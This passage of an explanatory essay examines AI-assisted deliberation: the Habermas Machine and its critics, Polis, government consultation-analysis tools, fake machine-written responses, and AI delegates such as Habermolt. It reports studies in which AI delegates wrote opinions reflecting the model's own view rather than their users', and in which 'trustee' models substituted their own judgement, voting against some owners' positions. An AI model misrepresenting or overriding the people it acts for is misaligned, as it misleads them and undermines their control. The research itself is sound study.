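This seems a good answer for the counting rule, because a group could discuss and choose the rule before the process starts. It works less well for the two language models. Cohen and Kugelberg also point out that changes to a model's parameters would change which statements the system selects, and no participant can inspect those parameters to see which statements they make more likely. Correcting the predictions would help with errors about a person's views, but it would not reveal that the generative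 model never wrote the statement the group would have liked best.

The DeepMind team worries more about people trusting the machine too little. Psychologists have found that people often distrust an algorithm's results even when it performs better than humans. Some people may trust the machine too much while others trust it too little. Researchers could test this by showing people identical statements, some attributed to a human and others to a machine. The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra calls for research along these lines in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM.

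### Approving a statement and reasoning together

Sætra's main objection is that a process for finding consensus without human interaction isn't deliberation at all. He imagines people in separate pods who develop policy by talking only to the machine. They would miss the disagreements and emotional reactions that help people understand what others value. He also points out that the study measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust and respect one another.

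His objection draws on a widely held view of why deliberation matters. In deliberative democracy, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains, a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it, and not merely from adding up what people want. On this view, the ablation result raises a concern about the Habermas Machine, because the part of the system that does most to win people's approval is an election among predicted preferences, which adds up what people want.

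Members cannot ask one another questions, but they do give reasons in their opinions, read other people's reasons in the group statement, and can answer them in their critiques. The revised statements received more approval than the first ones, even when the team controlled for the extra time and effort participants had put in, so the critiques seem to have improved the statements.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system has a narrow idea of democracy built into it, and that its designers misunderstood the philosopher they named it after. For Habermas, he says, the point of argument is to test claims against objections. People who argue in good faith have to be open to agreement, but they may well not reach it, and Habermas even describes consensus as "unattainable". In Palomo Hernández's view, DeepMind made agreement the system's product, when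 it should only be something participants are open to. Participants step in only four times, twice to write and twice to judge, and always alone. He compares this to the division of labour in a factory, where people perform small, separate tasks and the machine does the rest.

Part of this criticism fits the 2022 version better than the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández calls its idea of fairness utilitarian because the earlier system maximised average agreement, but the later one counts rankings. His broader point applies to both versions, since each uses people's preferences as inputs to a calculation, whereas he thinks deliberation should let people ask what their preferences ought to be. He also objects that an AI and its designers chose the questions, though he accepts that groups could use the system with their own.

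Tessler and colleagues presented their work before Palomo Hernández's article came out, but their account of common ground bears on his criticism. They say a group statement can record both where members agree and where they disagree, so members know what they still need to vote on or negotiate. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject. If so, the process need not produce agreement or end the debate.

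This describes what such a system could do more than what the team trained it to do. Both models learned from the statements that people rated or ranked highly, so an honest report of deadlock would be chosen only if members preferred it to a vague compromise. Tessler and colleagues warn that aiming for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements that say little.

Tessler and colleagues concede more to Sætra, whom they cite, agreeing that people who never interact may not develop trust and empathy. But participants may also speak more freely, because nobody will judge them for their views. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also often said that they had learned about other viewpoints. These answers are encouraging, but people can learn what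 others think without respecting them for it. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether trust and empathy are necessary for a good proposal, or for people to go on supporting it.

### Can AI teach people to find agreement?

Pearce, a former labour organiser, argues that if a machine writes the compromise, people may also lose the ability to write one themselves. In his experience, union members learn to disagree respectfully and find compromises through long rounds of conversations, surveys and meetings, and he thinks these skills carry over into the rest of their lives. People who send their opinions to a machine wouldn't get this practice.

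A newer experiment tries to use AI to provide the practice. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system whose users write a policy and try to win support for it. The team, which includes Michiel Bakker from the Habermas Machine project, began with 90 voice interviews with US residents about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones. When a user drafts a policy on one of these topics, a language model predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it, from 0 to 100%, and predicts again after each revision.

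The team randomly assigned 44 university students to one of two versions. In the full version, students could click on any interviewee to hear a 60-to-90-second recording of that person explaining their experiences and views. In the limited version, students saw how support rose or fell with each draft, but not why. Students with the recordings reported more success at seeing the issue from other people's perspectives, and the policies they wrote acknowledged other viewpoints more.

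This small study doesn't repeat the DeepMind experiments or test whether groups agree more easily. Part of the result relies on self-reports from students, who were competing for predicted support, with a $50 bonus for the best proposals. The model's predictions were also imperfect, matching the positions interviewees had reported beforehand about 82% of the time.

Even so, Agora is relevant to Sætra's objection. Both groups of students got feedback on what people would accept, but only one group heard people explain their reasons in their own voices. The difference between the groups suggests that hearing reasons matters separately from that feedback. Researchers could add such recordings to an AI mediator without bringing the whole group together, then test whether members trust each other more.

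### When the outcome matters

The participants in the DeepMind study had little reason to lie, because no policy depended on their answers. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine assumes people are sincere, and that some might learn to manipulate it with repeated use. They call for more research, including on ways to detect insincere opinions.

Rankings prevent the simple exaggeration that works with scores, but people can still gain by misreporting their preferences. In the original seven ballots, A wins, although two people rank the statements B, C, A. If those two pretend to prefer C to B, C beats both A and B by 4–3 and wins, so they get their second choice instead of their last. In the Habermas Machine's simulated election they could not cast such a ballot directly, because the machine predicts their rankings. They would have to write an opinion that misleads the reward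 model, which is harder, but practice or an AI assistant could help.

If the critique round gives dissenters more than their share of influence, a member who mostly agrees with a draft may also have a reason to exaggerate their objections to it.

These weaknesses would matter most in the applications closest to steering a civilisation. Tessler and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that several countries could use an AI mediator to work towards a shared text on international rules. The countries would have to agree beforehand to use it, and might leave the high-stakes details to ordinary negotiation. Governments would come with trained staff, secret limits on what they would accept and the reasons to bluff that Fearon described, so they could easily mislead a system that infers what each side wants from what that side writes.

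Approving a text also doesn't commit anyone to it. State A could endorse a joint statement this year and abandon it next year, when its position is stronger. Tessler and colleagues accept that a policy people support in principle can fail in practice if those involved don't trust each other. A procedure in which the parties never meet is unlikely to build that trust. Governments would therefore probably benefit most from using an AI mediator to write drafts for negotiators who still talk to each other.

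## Can AI-assisted deliberation include millions?

The groups that used the Habermas Machine had at most five members, while a country's decisions concern millions of people. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that public decision-making has three goals that pull against one another. Equality means that every voice counts the same, participation means that as many people as possible take part, and deliberation means that people think a question through before they settle it. Fishkin calls this a trilemma, because a method that achieves two of the goals tends to sacrifice the third. Tessler and colleagues illustrate it with familiar methods:

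- Elections and referendums give millions of people an equal vote, but voters needn't examine the question first.
- Online forums let large numbers of people argue, but organised interests or people with better access can dominate them.
- Deliberative Polls, a method associated with Stanford, give a sample of citizens balanced information and an equal say, but everyone else stays outside.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that deliberative exercises stay small because of their cost. A Deliberative Poll needs trained facilitators, a careful sample, a venue and payment for participants, so even well-funded ones include only a few hundred people. They think AI could prompt people to reflect on their first reaction, summarise thousands of contributions, and keep discussion civil and balanced, all at almost no extra cost per participant.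 Theirs is a position paper, and they say the evidence so far shows that AI can do these things in carefully designed settings, but not that it does them reliably.

Whether AI eases the trilemma depends on what participants do. Sending in a comment is taking part, but people deliberate only if they also hear other people's reasons and can answer them. It matters just as much whether anyone with power has to act on the result.

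The widest survey of real uses is *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. It covers 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common tools sort what people write, answer their questions about a participation process, or translate. Most of the projects are pilots or one-off efforts.

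### Voting on one another's statements

Polis is an open-source platform that lets thousands of people respond to each other without reading thousands of comments. Organisers post short "seed" statements on a topic. Participants vote agree, disagree or neutral on each one, and can add statements for others to vote on. They can't reply directly to a statement, which prevents many quarrels.

The software treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and groups people with similar rows. It then shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. This requires only the votes, not any analysis of the text.

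Suppose 70 of 100 participants fall into one group and 30 into another:

| Statement | Support in the group of 70 | Support in the group of 30 | Support overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Y | 60% | 70% | 63% |

A simple count puts X first, although most of the smaller group rejects it. One way to find common ground is to multiply the groups' levels of support. X then scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and Y scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so Y comes first.

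Enríquez and colleagues prefer software that finds agreement among statements participants wrote themselves over software that writes a statement for them, which risks replacing their own reasoning. By that standard, Polis is safer than the Habermas Machine, but it captures less because a vote doesn't record why somebody disagrees.

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of the same review, describes how the innovation lab Sitra used Polis across Finland in 2024. Sitra asked "What do you think, Finland?" and over 18,000 people voted on statements about various policy issues. Unlike survey respondents, they saw and judged one another's views, but they didn't have to defend their own or answer objections. The chapter mentions no decision that followed.

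Austria used the platform differently in 2022. Its Citizens' Climate Assembly, whose members had been discussing the subject in depth, put its first draft recommendations on Polis, where about 6,000 people took part. The assembly still had time to revise the recommendations in light of the public's votes. The exercise addressed two goals of the trilemma separately, with deliberation in the assembly and wider participation on Polis.

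### Sorting what people write

Governments also ask for comments in free text, and sometimes receive more than they can read. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million submissions through its online platform. One official reading a submission every minute would need about 18 years of full-time work to finish. Analysts used an AI tool to group the submissions by content.

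The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains how the British ministry does this with language models.

1. Several models read the responses and propose a list of main themes, along with rare ones that could be valuable.
2. Officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list.
3. Several models compare each response with the corrected list, and a theme counts only if most of them assign it.

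A complaint that a train was late and the station had no lift might count under both reliability and accessibility. The department has used the tool on 200,000 responses.

To test the third step, researchers compare the software's labels with human ones using an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared labels divided by the number people assigned plus the number the software assigned. If people put 100 responses under a theme, the software puts 110 there, and 80 responses are in both groups, the score is 160/210, or 0.76. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) report the same score for Consult, a similar government tool, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult ranked the themes in almost the same order as the experts did.

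The transport tool scored 0.75 when it and people assigned labels independently. It scored 0.93 in live use, where reviewers started from the tool's labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. People often accept an answer they see before giving their own, so the lower score is the better guide. In the independent test, the tool also missed about a quarter of the themes that people found.

The human check in step 2 should catch most common themes that are missing, but it is much weaker for rare ones. Department guidance for human analysts recommends reading 100 to 200 responses to build a list of themes. A sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including a view that one respondent in 100 holds, but only an 18% chance of including a view held by one in 1,000. Among 50,000 respondents, 50 people would hold that rarer view. However, the software does process every response, whereas human teams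 sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation.

Sources disagree on whether such tools serve all respondents equally well. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* states that the transport tool was systematically less accurate for specific demographic groups, but the department's own summary reports no evidence of such differences across the groups it could observe. The worry is still reasonable because these tools, like the Habermas Machine, may misinterpret non-standard English. Enríquez and colleagues also cite research in which language models' summaries under-represented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions.

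### The 50,000 responses about water

Consult's best-known use was in the Independent Water Commission's 2025 review of water regulation in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

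The government emphasises that Consult's sorting matched at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. F1 scores are a fairer test. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found the same pattern on a consultation about disability benefits, where 125 people checked 87,738 responses. The Incubator built the tool, so an independent evaluation would still be useful, but Consult seems about as consistent as trained people at this narrow task.

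The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns by organisations such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. Only 1,769 people or bodies responded directly. Those who joined a campaign were expressing a real opinion, but they mostly answered questions the campaign had chosen or signed a text it had written.

Policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and environmental groups had sent by email or post. This was sensible, since the documents were technical and didn't follow the questionnaire. But it meant that organisations able to write such documents got an expert's attention, while responses from the public were usually reported only as percentages. In 2025 the UK government announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every response, though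 they would still review the themes and the sorting.

The government later chose to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, and says the tool helped it decide sooner. But the responses only informed the Commission's recommendations, which the government was free to reject. The respondents also did not deliberate, since each answered alone and the software summarised their answers afterwards.

### Responses written by machines

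The four campaigns had to find tens of thousands of willing people. One person with a language model could write as many responses in an afternoon. Consult sorted the water responses for about half a penny each, and writing a short fake response probably doesn't cost much more.

The 970 responses from the campaign group WildFish followed a single template, so the Commission could easily recognise them, and it considered them separately. A language model can word every response differently, invent a personal story for each and spread them over several weeks, so software that looks for copies would miss them.

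How much harm a flood of fake responses does depends on how officials use the responses. If they're looking for arguments they hadn't thought of, repeated versions of the same argument add nothing. But sorting tools report how common each theme is, and fake responses distort those figures.

Polis has a different weakness. Suppose fake accounts in the earlier example vote alike, so the software treats them as a third group. If all of them support X and only 10% support Y, X keeps its score of 0.18 while Y falls from 0.42 to 0.04. Once there are enough fake accounts to count as a group, the rule that protects minorities gives them something close to a veto, even if real people outnumber them.

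Enríquez and colleagues discuss the objection that a democracy needs to know which messages really come from its members, and that unlimited synthetic text makes this impossible to know. They propose using AI to help people express themselves and understand one another, not to speak for them. They point to platforms that verify users' identities but allow pseudonyms, and that limit how much each user can post. The identity checks seem to matter most, because a limit per account does little if anyone can open a thousand accounts. But these checks exclude people who lack documents or are afraid to give their names to a government.

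Choosing participants by lot gives stronger protection. If organisers draw names from a register of residents, nobody can get a seat by sending more messages. But this limits deliberation to small groups again, and AI was supposed to enlarge them.

### Many conversations at once

Organisers could keep the groups small and run many of them. The OECD cites advice to divide participants into groups of six to eight. One million people in groups of seven would need about 143,000 facilitators at the same time, so the method depends on software that can do at least part of a facilitator's work.

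In 2021, Chile tried AI-assisted deliberation on a modest scale. The Senate and its partners, including Stanford, brought 514 citizens together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare. An AI facilitator called Alice shared out speaking time and encouraged everyone to join in. The participants deliberated, but they made up fewer than one in 30,000 Chileans.

Waves, a trial in the London borough of Camden, tries to connect such a group with a larger public. The think tank Demos runs it with local councils and other partners, and describes the first half in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. More than 1,200 residents answered a question about what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. The organisers randomly selected 41 of them to reflect the borough's population, and these 41 discussed the subject in three online sessions. The wider public could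 then comment on their ideas before the small group returned to reach its conclusions.

Part of the discussion had a trained facilitator. In the rest, participants ran the conversation themselves and the software prompted those who hadn't spoken. Between 83% and 93% agreed that they had opportunities to share their views in the self-run sessions, but Demos gives no matching figure for the facilitated ones. Some groups sat in silence at first, and one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word". Several people found 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long. Demos concludes that it is too early to say whether groups need one.

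The trial was still running in January 2026, so it had produced no conclusions for the council to accept or reject. About one in 30 of the original participants deliberated in its deep phase. The others contributed at the beginning and could react later, as in Austria.

Total participant counts can hide this difference. The OECD describes the Habermas Machine study as a virtual assembly of 5,734 participants, but they worked in separate small groups and no statement represented all of them.

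Tessler and colleagues propose combining such groups in stages. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI mediator finds common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which should make errors easier to find. If one model summarized all 1,000 opinions at once, people would struggle to tell whether the summary contained opinions that nobody held. Tessler and colleagues say the proposal still needs testing.

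A minority view can also be lost at each level. If each statement followed the majority below it, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000, could decide the outcome even if the other 784 disagreed. A mediator that writes compromises would soften this effect, but once a view is dropped from a table's statement, no one can raise it at the next level unless the participants can object there too.

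### From a borough to humanity

The same scheme would need ten levels for eight billion people. If every level followed its majority, a suitably distributed 0.6% of humanity could decide the result, since 0.6 to the tenth power is about 0.006. Each person's opinion would pass through ten rounds of summary, most of them among people who share no language with that person.

AI has probably made more progress on translation than on any other part of this problem. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe used machine translation to help people contribute in all 24 official EU languages. But models still have to sort and summarise the translated contributions. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that language models' values are closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that the models perform worse in other languages. Such a slant might affect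 a minority of participants in a national exercise, but it would affect most participants in a global one.

The larger gap is that humanity has no parliament to receive the result of a global deliberation. The water review had a government that could change the law, and Camden has a council that can change its care services. The OECD assumes such a body exists when it notes that decisions ultimately remain with elected representatives. Enríquez and colleagues do too, because they want people and their institutions to make formal decisions, with language models kept at a distance. The result of a global deliberation would go to nearly 200 governments, and each could welcome the parts it liked and ignore the rest.

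## Can an AI delegate represent a person?

Every form of mass participation described so far is limited by people's time, because they still have to read, write and vote, even with AI's help. An AI delegate, an agent that argues, votes or negotiates for a particular person in their absence, would remove this limit.

*Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys, gives everyday examples of decisions that people miss. A tenants' committee considers a rent increase, or an online community rewrites its rules, and most of those affected find out afterwards. The problem is much worse for decisions that shape a civilisation's trajectory, because nobody could follow them all.

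### A test of faithful representation

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a delegate represents a person well if the group reaches a result as good for its members, on average, as the one it would have reached with the person present. The paper argues that the delegate doesn't need to copy the person exactly, because style rarely affects the result. It also argues that comparing single replies is too weak a test, because a small error in one round can change the next draft and everyone's response to it.

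Let ω be the outcome and Q(ω) the value that each member places on it. The test then measures this gap:

gap = the largest difference, over all procedures and values considered, between the average Q(ω) with the people themselves and the average Q(ω) with delegates in their place

A perfect delegate has a gap of zero. Testing several procedures matters because a bad delegate can pass under one of them. Suppose you are one of five voters and the other four vote yes. Under majority rule, your delegate's vote wouldn't change the result, so even a delegate that always misjudged your preference would pass. It could fail under a rule that requires unanimity.

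Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea only on the Habermas Machine's procedure, and replaced only the step in which people criticise a draft. They trained language models on the critiques of 1,828 participants, then had the models write critiques on behalf of 462 others. One of these people supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model raised the same objection, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

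When the trained models wrote one or all of a group's critiques, the final statements scored about as well as they did with the real critiques. However, the scores came from a model that predicts people's agreement, not from participants. The researchers also noticed that the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques, so replacing one person's critique is a weak test, like the four-against-one vote. They intended the delegates for simulating and improving procedures, and did not recommend them as substitutes for accountable people.

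### How Habermolt works

For *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website to study AI delegates. By late May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

1. Interview: an agent asks its user about their views.
2. Memory: the agent decides what to keep and writes it into a document that it uses in every deliberation.
3. Joining: on a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion without consulting the user. A user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews them on that topic first.
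4. Ranking: agents can read everyone's opinions and propose statements for the whole group. Each agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
5. Revision: users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform immediately recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user the action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them.

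Deliberations have no fixed end. When an agent adds a statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the other agents next look at it.

The agent influences the person it represents from its first question. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but may lean against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

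### Whose opinions did the agents write?

Low and colleagues used text embeddings to measure how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. A higher figure means more similar opinions.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without consulting the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| On users' own systems, outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
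| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of these agents had substantial notes on their users. Opinions from agents with longer notes were, if anything, slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15). The team suspects that agents express the language model's own view of a topic instead of the user's.

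This is worrying, but the evidence is limited. Only 33 opinions came after a topic interview, and people who complete one may hold stronger or more unusual views than people who don't. Variety also doesn't prove accuracy, since an agent could write a distinctive opinion that its user rejects.

If the team is right, adding more delegates won't solve the problem, because shared errors don't cancel in a large group the way random errors partly do. Suppose 45% of a population supports a proposal, and four delegates in five know their owners' views. If the other fifth guess at random, the delegates report 46% support and the proposal still fails. If that fifth all adopt the same model's favourable view, the delegates report 56% support and it passes.

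The team also compared ten ways of writing the group's statement across ten deliberations. Two language models compared each statement with a plain one that a single model had written from all the opinions, and chose the one that better fitted each agent's opinion and notes. They also rated how close each statement was to a usable policy.

| Method | Wins against the plain statement (judge 1, judge 2) | Usable as policy, 1 to 5 (judge 1, judge 2) |
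|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's ranking by agents | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between specificity and support, because a statement that names who must do what by when will lose some supporters. That makes sense, but the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. The specific statement lost about three-quarters of its comparisons according to one judge and won 87% according to the other. No users rated the statements. The team had also worried that agents would distort their users' views to write a winning statement, but the methods that separated writing from ranking did worse.

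Users could have corrected any of this, but only 8 of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied. But Low and Duys found that getting people to come back and check on their agents was at least as hard as representing them, and they point out that people won't bother if nothing depends on the outcome. Corrections mostly went into the agent's memory, so they affected its future opinions. Similar mistakes in past deliberations stayed until the user found each one, so users have more to check as their agents do more for them. The platform also can't distinguish a user correcting a mistake from one who has changed their mind.

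### How much would people tell a delegate?

Neglecting a delegate may be a reasonable choice. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people, Alice and Bob, who each decide how much to tell a delegate. Each person's preference is a point on a line. The AI starts from a default point, its assumption about people in general, and moves towards the owner's true position as the owner reveals more. The joint decision is the average of the two delegates' positions, and each person wants to keep this loss small:

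loss = (own position − decision)² + effort of informing the delegate

Suppose the default is 0 and effort is −ln(1 − share revealed), the formula from the team's simulations. If Alice and Bob both want 3, each reveals two-thirds of their preference. Both delegates then argue for 2, so the decision is 2, although both people wanted 3. If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants −3, each reveals eight-ninths, and the decision is 0, the same as if they had attended in person.

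Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. People with opposing preferences tell their delegates more, because each has to counteract the other, while like-minded people leave the work to each other. Nobody reveals everything, though this follows from the assumption that complete disclosure would take infinite effort. The researchers don't model the decision to use a delegate, but they work out when delegates leave the pair better off. In the like-minded case, each person loses 1 from the poor decision and about 1.1 from the effort, so delegates are better only if each person would lose more than about 2.1 by attending.

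Larger groups would make the problem worse. If everyone in a group of n people wants 3, what Alice tells her delegate moves the average by only 1/n as much. With the same numbers, nobody would tell their delegate anything once the group had 18 members, and the group would settle on the AI's default. Real people don't weigh effort this strictly, or few would vote in national elections. Still, the model shows how the shortage of attention that delegates are supposed to solve can return when people have to inform them.

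### Predicting people from little information

If owners say little about what they want, a delegate has to infer the rest. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests how well digital twins, models that imitate particular people using data about them, can do this. Augmented democracy is the idea that such twins could let citizens take positions on individual policies instead of choosing between party platforms.

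During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models were also usually more accurate than assuming that people prefer whatever their side's candidate proposes.

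He then scored each proposal by the share of comparisons it won. The scores from a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in the whole group's scores. Adding predicted choices for about 51 more people raised this to about 75%. The gain was smaller for larger samples, and he describes the method as effective for samples below about 30% of the group.

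Simulated voters can improve an estimate of what a population wants while getting nearly a quarter of individual choices wrong. That may be good enough for an opinion poll, but a person whose delegate makes those mistakes has reason to complain. All six models were also less accurate at predicting the choices of conservatives and people without a college education. The experiment first appeared in 2024 and used models of the GPT-3.5 generation, so newer ones may well do better.

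The voting rule matters too. *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that the models chose less consistently on complex ballots than on simple ones. AI stand-ins for people who abstained helped recover fair results under proportional rules such as equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support.

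Company votes might be a good place to test AI delegates with real people. Small investors often own shares through funds, whose managers vote for them without knowing what they want. When Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible joined. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns from interviews and past choices, explains its votes and accepts corrections. A fund would add up its investors' predicted probabilities of supporting a proposal, each weighted by the investor's share of the fund.

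| Investor | Share of the fund | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.4 |
| B | 25% | 0.9 |
| C | 20% | 0.7 |

Here support is 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.7, or 58.5%. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, only B and C count as supporters and support is 45%. The vote of a fund that follows its majority would therefore depend on whether it rounds, which the proposal leaves open.

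Fulay and colleagues haven't tested their proposal. They call AI representatives "incorruptible", which is hard to reconcile with their own warnings about manipulation and biased training data. But they are right that company votes offer an unusually fair test, because most small investors have almost no influence to lose.

### Voting as you would, or for your own good

Suppose you favour a policy that, on the best evidence, will leave you worse off in ten years. Even a delegate that knew your views perfectly would have to decide whether to vote for it. Political theorists use "delegate" more narrowly, for a representative who votes as the constituents would, and call one who follows their own judgement a trustee. The politician Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gives up his judgement for their opinion "betrays, instead of serving" them.

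Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted for each of them. In the first role, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes or a no would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. It then added up the scores, with later periods counting for less:

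U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

Suppose a yes scores 30, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70 over six periods, while a no scores 50 in each. If α is 1, all periods count equally, and yes wins by 340 to 300. If α is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, and no wins by about 98 to 80. Because α determines how much weight the trustee gives the long run, the owner might want to choose it. The team also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

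On contested questions such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that favoured the long term moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave when it wasn't voting for anyone. With GPT-4o, agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83%. The shift varied greatly between groups of voters:

| Imaginary voters | Votes matching the default when the model predicted the person's vote | Votes matching the default when it acted as a long-term trustee |
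|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

A Republican with such a trustee would find it voting against their own position on a large share of contested questions.

The case for trustees rests on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Long-term trustees mostly moved towards the expert view on these topics. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to almost 100%. One exception was GPT-4o mini, whose agreement with economists on tariffs fell from 64% to 3%, which the paper attributes to unstable answers. Every model's default already matched the experts on all five topics, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned well or returned to their defaults. A better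 test would use questions on which the default is wrong.

Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could tell whether a trustee's vote had served them. Real owners would also need a way to hold a trustee to account, as the electors of Bristol could by voting Burke out, but few Habermolt users even checked what their agents had said. So it seems safer for a delegate to vote as its owner would and offer its own judgement as advice beforehand. Fulay and colleagues think that people should at least know when a system is substituting its judgement for theirs. Reading advice takes attention, however, and a delegate that knows little about its owner may fall back on the model's default whether it votes as a trustee or as its owner would.

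### Can anyone deliberate in your place?

Voting through a delegate is easier to defend than deliberating through one, because deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part. Suppose a driver opposes a new bus lane, and her delegate hears from a disabled neighbour who can't get to work without it. If the delegate sticks to the driver's stated view, the group is only counting preferences. If it changes its position, the group has the agreement of someone who hasn't changed her mind and may object when she finds out. Jarrett and colleagues propose a test under which the delegate should give way exactly when the driver would have. But even a delegate that always passed this test would leave her without the experience that might have changed how she sees the road and her neighbour.

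Low and Duys accept much of this. Like Pearce, they worry that people could lose the skill of arguing things through. They also agree that predicting what someone wants doesn't give an agent permission to act for that person. Users might still learn something from reading the winning statement afterwards, but Habermolt provides no way to tell whether the deliberation or something else changed a user's mind.

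Low and Duys reply that delegates should stand in for people who are absent, not replace those already in the room. Most tenants, citizens and shareholders have no part in most decisions that affect them, and an imperfect voice they can correct may be better than none. Low and Duys founded the platform, so they have an interest in this argument, but it is a good one where people would otherwise have no say.

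The argument is less convincing if delegates weaken other forms of participation. Once a council can consult 100,000 delegates overnight, it has less reason to pay for an assembly of 100 residents, and residents have less reason to attend. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge the same danger for shareholders, who might disengage further if they left every decision to an AI. A delegate could also misrepresent its owner, who would then be counted as a participant even though their views were still missing.

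Delegates could instead help people decide which issues need their attention. In the shareholder proposal, the AI would also point out the few votes that touch on an investor's core values. A citizen's delegate could do the same, prompting the driver to attend the meeting about the bus lane and handling routine votes for her. She would still take part in the arguments that matter most to her, provided the delegate could tell which ones those were.

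## Does steering need a single world authority?

In the bargaining example, State A couldn't credibly promise to leave B alone next year because there was no higher authority to enforce the promise. A global deliberation has a similar problem, since no institution would be required to carry out its result. A single world authority could solve both problems, and Nick Bostrom has argued that humanity will probably end up with something like one.

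### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

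The agency could take very different forms:

- A state, which might be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship.
- A superintelligent machine that no one else could threaten or thwart. It might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so that people hardly noticed it.
- A set of shared values. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same goals, Bostrom would count them together as one agency.
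- A moral code that tells its followers to treat other followers better than outsiders.

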